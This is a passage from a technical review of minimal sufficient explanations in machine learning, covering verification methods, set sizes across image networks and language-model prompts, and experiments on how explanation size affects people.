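*Explaining, Fast and Slow* shrinks the network by merging neurons that behave similarly. The merged network outputs a range for each class, wide enough to include the original network's score. If the ranges show that a set is sufficient for the merged network, it is also sufficient for the original. If the ranges overlap, the method looks for an altered input that changes the original network's class. If it can't confirm one, it splits some of the merged neurons again and repeats the check.

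In the toy network, the third feature alone is sufficient. Merging all three hidden neurons hides this, because the class ranges become 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. Merging only two of the neurons gives 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, and the proof succeeds on the smaller network. (The example simplifies how the method combines neurons.)

Merging cut the time by 41% for handwritten digits, 36% for small photographs and 56% for traffic signs. Given enough time, the method ends with the same set as ordinary remove-and-verify, so the savings affect the set's size only when time is limited. After 100 seconds, the average set for a digit had 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 without merging.

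*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses work from one check to the next. When the verifier splits a problem into cases, it records combinations of neuron states that can't occur together. These combinations remain impossible if the next check allows only a subset of the same inputs, so the verifier can skip them.

Reusing combinations recorded in earlier checks nearly doubled the speed of another verification task but did little for sufficient sets. For traffic signs, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any reusable combinations. Within the time limit, the average set for those images fell from 849 features to 844. Reuse probably helped so little because the records carry over only after a failed or unfinished check, when the search holds more features fixed and so narrows the region. After a successful check, the search frees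 different features, and the old records may no longer apply.

One can also train a network to produce small sufficient sets itself. Bassan, Eliav and Gur's network is penalized during training for large sets and for sets that fail to preserve the prediction when the other features change. This avoids a long search for each input, but the network can still return a set that is insufficient or larger than necessary. A verifier could test whether the set is sufficient with one check, and whether it is subset-minimal with one more check for each feature in the set.

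### Allowing rare exceptions

Marques-Silva expresses worst-case sufficiency as a probability. When we fix the features in the set and draw the others at random, the output must stay the same with probability exactly 1. Lowering this threshold to 0.95, for example, can allow much smaller sets.

When 21 people vote unanimously, fixing eleven of their votes guarantees the result. If each of the other voters is equally likely to vote either way, fixing seven votes preserves the result 97% of the time and fixing six preserves it 94% of the time. At a threshold of 95%, the smallest set has seven votes instead of eleven.

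The smaller size depends on the assumed probabilities, as with any random replacement. Holding an extra feature fixed can also lower the probability that the output stays the same, as it did for the four-feature decision tree, so testing the removal of one feature at a time no longer proves that a set is subset-minimal.

A weaker guarantee, that a certain share of the free features' combinations preserve the output, can be harder to check exactly than worst-case sufficiency. For one linear model, checking worst-case sufficiency is easy, because it only requires setting each free feature to its least favourable value. Finding the exact share requires counting the combinations that preserve the output. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* lists this as #P-complete, a class of counting problems that computer scientists believe to be even harder than the second level of the polynomial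 hierarchy. For a single decision tree, the count is easy. In practice, an estimate is often good enough, and about 2,000 random draws estimate a share near 95% to within one percentage point. However, the draws can miss rare but serious exceptions, which are the main reason to want a worst-case proof.

### Large sets and impossible inputs

Worst-case sets can be too long for people to read, with 204 pixels or even 844 features. A long list may still describe the model accurately. If changing pixels left off a shorter list can alter the class, the shorter list doesn't guarantee the output. That guarantee matters to an auditor, but a long list doesn't help someone who wants to understand the prediction. Length is much less of a problem for tables, where the smallest sets often have only a few columns.

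However, many of those small sets depend on a small radius. When Refaeli and colleagues let the numerical columns of the heart data vary over their full range instead of within 0.1, the average set under the stricter test grew from 29% of the features to 61%. With a tiny radius, a set can be empty, so its size reflects how close the input is to a decision boundary more than which features the model uses.

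The other objection is the earlier one about strange inputs, some of which can't exist, such as a pregnant man. Cooper and Amgoud study the effect of excluding the impossible ones. A set that is sufficient over all inputs is also sufficient over the possible ones, so the smallest set can't get larger and may get smaller. For example, suppose a model returns 1 if either of two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When both are 0, guaranteeing the output normally requires holding both fixed. If the first feature can be 1 only when the second is also 1, holding the second at 0 is enough, because the first must then also be 0.

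But excluding impossible inputs also brings in features that the model never uses, just as drawing realistic values did for the debt-collector column. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a model returns the last of its 21 yes-or-no features, and in every possible input that feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are. If all 21 are 1, any ten of the first twenty form a subset-minimal sufficient set once impossible inputs are excluded. There are 184,756 such sets, besides the one that contains only the last feature. The smallest set still has one feature, but the number of relevant features rises from one to 21.

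Their remedy is to discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. Here, only the last feature remains. Finding these explanations is considerably harder than finding ordinary ones, so they also propose checking only a sample of inputs, such as a dataset. This is much faster, but a set sufficient for every input in the sample can still fail for a possible input outside it.

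## Interpreting the sizes that studies have measured

Published causal counts are often very small, such as 5% of the pixels in a photograph or an eighth of the worked examples in a prompt. A small count may reflect the model, the data it learned from, or the search and baseline used to measure it. Only experiments with people can show whether they find a small set easier to use.

### Fifteen image classifiers

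Kelly and colleagues measured sufficient sets for 15 image networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. They used ReX, which ranks pixels and reveals them in order until the network predicts the original class again. They kept the settings and random seed the same for every network and replaced hidden pixels with zeros. The table gives the average share of the image that the set covers for the 500 photographs with known labels.

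| Network | All images | Classified correctly | Misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v1 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 89.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 89.4% |
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v2 | 6.5% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 89.4% |
| EVA-02 Large V1 | 6.6% | 6.4% | 8.2% | 89.0% |
| EVA-02 Large V2 | 7.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% | 89.4% |
| ConvNext-V2 Large | 8.1% | 7.5% | 12.2% | 88.0% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 90.0% |
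| ViT Huge V2 | 10.3% | 10.2% | 11.3% | 87.2% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 82.8% |
| ResNet152-B A1 | 14.2% | 13.7% | 16.6% | 82.8% |
| ResNet152-B A2 | 14.4% | 13.6% | 18.7% | 84.2% |
| ViT Huge V1 | 15.6% | 15.4% | 17.0% | 88.2% |
| Inception V4 | 23.0% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 84.0% |
| Inception V3 | 23.9% | 23.1% | 27.1% | 80.0% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 25.0% | 24.6% | 26.5% | 81.4% |

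On the other 500 photographs, no network's average differed from these by more than 1.3 percentage points. Accuracy doesn't explain all of the differences between networks. ConvNext-V2 Large and ViT Huge V1 both classify about 88% of the images correctly, but ViT Huge V1 needs almost twice as much of the image. Kelly and colleagues conclude that larger networks tend to have smaller sets, although both ViT Huge networks have larger sets than ViT Large.

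The sets also lie in different places. Kelly and colleagues compared pairs of sets using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. The coefficient averaged only 0.14 to 0.30 between the most accurate networks of the five families. For a photograph of a pinwheel, only two of the five networks had sets with any pixels in common.

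Some of this comes from the difference in size. EVA Giant's sets cover about 5% of a correctly classified image and Inception V4's cover 22%, so the coefficient could reach only about 0.38 even if the smaller set always lay inside the larger one. The measured value of 0.14 means that a little over a third of EVA Giant's pixels are also in Inception V4's set, compared with the 22% we would expect if the two sets were unrelated.

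Low overlap doesn't prove that two networks need different pixels, because a photograph often contains several sufficient sets and Kelly and colleagues compared only the one that ReX ranked highest for each network. Running each network on the other's set would be a more direct test.

### Concentration, overfitting or tolerance of masks

Kelly and colleagues call the size of these sets a network's "concentration", and describe the largest networks as myopic because they use so little of the image. But even if the pixels in a set are enough by themselves, the network may also use others when it has the whole image. Kelly and colleagues accept that their sets need not contain all the relevant information.

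The sizes are also upper bounds, and some are probably well above the minimum. In an earlier study, Carter and colleagues used a gradient-based search on Inception v3 and needed only 9.1% of the image on average, compared with 23.9% in the table. Their test was also harder, because the visible pixels had to give the class at least 90% confidence. They included only photographs that the network already classified this confidently, which may explain some of the gap. The difference in search methods probably explains the rest, so the differences between networks in the table may partly reflect how well ReX ranks pixels for each one.

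Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. An overfitted network does well on its training images and worse on new ones, but the networks with the smallest sets are among the most accurate on new images. If they rely on a shortcut, the shortcut must work throughout ImageNet.

These networks may instead cope better with blank space. EVA and ConvNext-V2 networks begin their training by filling in hidden parts of images, which may have prepared them for this.

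Other evidence points the opposite way. When Carter and colleagues trained networks with a random fifth of the pixels set to zero, the sufficient sets grew. However, they also dropped a fifth of the pixels at test time, so each set had to remain sufficient with more pixels removed. Hase and colleagues retrained language models on masked text, and these models were likewise less confident on small sets that had been sufficient for the ordinary model.

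Repeating the 15-network study with a blurred image as the baseline would help settle this. If EVA and ConvNext still had the smallest sets, their tolerance of zeros could not be the whole explanation.

### Pixels that mean nothing to people

In a study first posted in 2020, Carter and colleagues worked mostly with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as "ship" and "cat". Using backward selection, they found that networks could reach 99% confidence with less than 5% of an image's 1,024 pixels on average (5% is about 51 pixels). The networks were slightly more confident on the best 5% of the pixels than on the complete images.

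Four people tried to classify 100 of these images with only the chosen 5% of pixels visible. They were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for complete images. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

This could be due to the particular networks, so Carter and colleagues trained new ones from scratch on only the chosen pixels. The table shows the test accuracy of three types of network, with two comparisons that use a random 5% of the pixels.

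| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Complete | Chosen 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Complete | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Chosen 5% | Chosen 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The third row shows that these networks do no better than guessing when given a random 5% of the pixels, so their accuracy on masked images depends on which pixels are kept.

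The fourth row is the main evidence that the dataset is partly responsible. A new network doesn't share the old one's quirks, so it can learn to classify the chosen pixels and pass the test only if they follow patterns that recur in both the training images and new ones. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't favor the shape of a ship over a few pixels that predict "ship" just as well.

The same happened on ImageNet. An Inception v3 network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the original network on complete images. Many of the chosen pixels were outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo, which probably appears in many of the dataset's panda photographs.

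### How much of this comes from the dataset

The retraining experiment has a problem because the original network also selected the pixels shown in the test images, and did so to preserve its own prediction. The new network could therefore learn to infer that prediction from the pattern of visible pixels.

The study's results for mixed pairs of networks suggest that this happened. ResNet20 is 92.5% accurate on complete images, but reached 94.9% when it was trained and tested on pixels that ResNet18 had chosen. A network is unlikely to do better with a twentieth of the image unless the choice of pixels helped it. VGG16 also reached 94.9% on ResNet18's pixels, almost exactly ResNet18's accuracy.

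The random pixels don't have this problem, because no network chose them. New networks classified about half of the images correctly from a random 5% of the pixels, five times the rate for guessing. So a network can identify many CIFAR-10 images from a few scattered pixels, perhaps by their colours, but the figures of 93% to 95% overstate how much of this ability comes from the dataset alone.

The chosen pixels also depend heavily on the network used to choose them. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% sets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on the same sets. Blacking out 95% of an image alters it, and a search that tests thousands of ways to do so can exploit one network's weaknesses. Carter and colleagues nonetheless contrast their sets with adversarial examples, because the visible pixels are unaltered.

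Combining several networks reduces this effect. When Carter and colleagues averaged the outputs of five ResNet18s, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.1% and the sufficient sets grew, probably because a set had to be sufficient for several networks at once.

The later 15-network study shows that sets of about 5% also occur in much larger and newer networks. However, Kelly and colleagues report that ReX's sets almost always lie inside or overlap the outline a person would draw around the object, whereas the earlier ImageNet sets were concentrated near the image borders. ReX starts with large rectangles, so it tends to find compact regions, while a gradient-based search can pick pixels from anywhere. When an image has many sufficient sets, the location of those found may depend as much on the search as on the network.

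### Whether set size can reveal mistakes

In the 15-network study, every network had larger sets on average for the images it misclassified than for those it classified correctly. After allowing for differences between the networks, Kelly and colleagues estimated the gap at 2.6 percentage points. The gap was 3.3 points in a smaller check on 50 images from another collection, Caltech-256, but the 15 networks together made only 37 mistakes on those images.

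Carter and colleagues found that misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold they tried. The same was true on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and other corruptions. The researchers had expected larger sets for misclassified images, because the networks were less confident about them and so could lose less confidence before falling below the threshold.

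The difference may come from which mistakes each study counted. Carter and colleagues included only images that the network classified with confidence above the threshold, so they measured confident mistakes. Kelly and colleagues included every mistake and required only that the original class get the highest score again. When a network gives two classes similar scores, it may take many pixels to keep the wrong class's score higher. Applying both tests to the same images would show whether this is the reason.

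Kelly and colleagues propose comparing the size of a new set with the sizes of sets from earlier correct and incorrect classifications, as an extra check on the network's answer. They acknowledge that the effect is small and may have limited practical use. Because the results conflict, anyone who tries this would also have to test whether a large set suggests a correct or an incorrect answer for their own network and search.

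### Shortening the examples in a prompt

The most detailed measurement for language models so far is the 2026 study by Alfageeh and colleagues. They used ddmin to shorten a prompt's worked examples without changing the logical formulas that six models wrote for programming requests. The search removed 65.3% of the characters on average. The table gives the results at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

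| Model | Parameters | Removed at temperature 0 | Removed at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 48.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 63.5% | 72.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32 billion | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72 billion | 79.8% | 78.4% |

Larger models generally needed less of the text. Alfageeh and colleagues estimate that each additional 10 billion parameters allows the search to remove another 4.3 percentage points of the text, but size accounts for only about half of the variation. For example, Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, needed much less of the text than Mistral, with 24 billion.

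They also report that a model's family accounts for 91% of the variation. However, this analysis treats each of the six models as its own category, even though they come from four families. The 91% mostly reflects how similarly each model behaved at both temperatures, so we can't use it to separate the effect of family from that of size. Within both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model needed less text.

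All these percentages come from a single set of examples, 1,749 characters long, and two test cases. A more repetitive set would probably have allowed more cuts, and a wider range of test cases would probably have allowed fewer. The shortened prompts were not fully reliable, since only four of the six models reproduced the original formulas every time in ten further runs at temperature 0.

Alfageeh and colleagues infer that models need the pattern of the examples, such as labels and logical symbols, more than the content. Their figures only partly support this. The search removed 73% of the notes on how one request relates to the next, but it removed more of the requirements' labels (54%) than of the text that states each requirement (46%).

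As with the pixel sets, the smallest prompts often suited only one model. At temperature 0, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's shortened prompt produced no usable output from any of the other five models. At temperature 0.5, the search kept more of the text, and the resulting prompt worked on all five with an average accuracy of 93%. A search for a short prompt that works on several models should therefore test candidates on all of them.

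*Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage for the larger model when language models rewrote 60 prompts more briefly. With the best method for each model, Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) cut the prompts to 4% of their length, and Qwen-2.5 (32 billion) cut them to 17%. The outputs scored about equally well for similarity to the originals.

The prompts averaged 128 words, so 4% is about five words. That is very little for a question with its context, which suggests the similarity score was lenient. Rewriting also introduces new words, so the length of the rewritten prompt doesn't measure how much of the original was needed.

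### What explanation size does to people

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, directly tested the effect of an explanation's size. They wrote sets of rules about which food or medicine imaginary aliens should get, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether it would change if one fact changed. Of 900 people recruited online, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

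Each extra line in the rules added about one second to the time people took, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. People also rated longer explanations as harder to use. Length had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy first and could take longer.

These results suggest that a plain count of features leaves out much of the effort, since one unfamiliar concept added as much time as five or six more lines.

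A small model can also be easy to predict without leading to better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices. The model used either two or eight of the facts, and its weights were visible or hidden.

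People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

Visible weights even made it harder to catch a serious mistake. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see the weights corrected the price less. The difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect that the extra information distracted people from the apartment itself. People who saw all eight weights made the least accurate estimates overall.

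Larger explanations can increase trust even when they reduce understanding. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical software in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the software too much, while short explanations reduced both. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to believe long written explanations that seem plausible, without checking the reasoning. Fürnkranz (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, found no strong preference for short rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some subjects. If people find longer explanations more convincing, asking which explanation they prefer is a poor way to decide how long an explanation should be.

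The best size also depends on the task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used simulated users to compare explanations. Sparse explanations were best for predicting a model's output under time pressure, but faithful ones did equally well without that pressure. Faithful explanations were best for finding out whether a model uses a forbidden feature, presumably because a short list can leave that feature out.

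The choice of unit can matter more than the number of units. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how much highlighting one, two or three parts of a passage helps in predicting a language model's answers. Highlighted sentences helped more than highlighted tokens at all three sizes. A sentence contains many tokens, so an explanation with one sentence may count as smaller than one with three tokens and still give the reader much more information.

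None of these experiments gave people smallest sufficient sets of different sizes. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on using typical examples to explain predictions made from tables, still lists the effect of explanation size on speed and performance as a subject for future research.

### Short explanations that cover many images

A set of pixels explains the model's output for one image, but an analyst may want an explanation that holds for many images. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use concepts instead of pixels as features. Each concept is a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to a word, such as "harbour" or "forest". They erase a concept from the representation and check whether the predicted class changes.

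Canizales and colleagues searched for minimal sufficient and contrastive sets of concepts in groups of images with the same outcome, such as all correctly classified cats. Although a group could have thousands of explanations, ten or fewer were usually enough to cover every image in it. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than those with three or more. They conclude that there is little need to search for long explanations.

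Part of this pattern comes from how they count. An explanation covers an image only if the image has or lacks each concept as the explanation specifies, so each added concept is another condition to meet. They also divide the images among many more long explanations than short ones, since 300 concepts form 44,850 possible pairs and almost 4.5 million triples. One of their searches stopped at two concepts, so they tested longer sets less thoroughly.

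An explanation with wide coverage may not make sense. For satellite images of farmland, two of the five explanations with the widest coverage were the single concepts "fairy" and "coal". We can't tell from a count of one concept whether the network relied on something odd or the direction labelled "fairy" represents something else that farmland images share.

### Checks to make on a small set

*MiSS* (2026), a method for explaining classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, limits its guarantee to the given input, its division into parts, the way of altering them and the threshold. Someone who wants to conclude more than this from a small set can run some further checks:

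- Test random sets of the same size. If many of them also preserve the output, there is nothing special about the features in the set.
- Repeat the search with another method and another baseline. If the size doubles or the set moves to a different part of the image, the first result depended heavily on those choices.
- Remove the set and keep everything else. If the output stays the same, the remaining features are also sufficient, and the set is only one of several reasons. Kelly and Chockler search for sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary.
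- Try the set on a second copy of the model, trained from a different random start. If it fails, it may still explain the first model's output, but it is weak evidence of a pattern in the data.
- When the output varies between runs, repeat the test many times. A shortened prompt that works 70% of the time will pass two tests in a row about half the time.
- Show people the set without the rest of the input, and ask them to predict what the model will do when a feature changes. If they do no better than people who haven't seen it, the set may be small and correct but it hasn't helped them understand the model.
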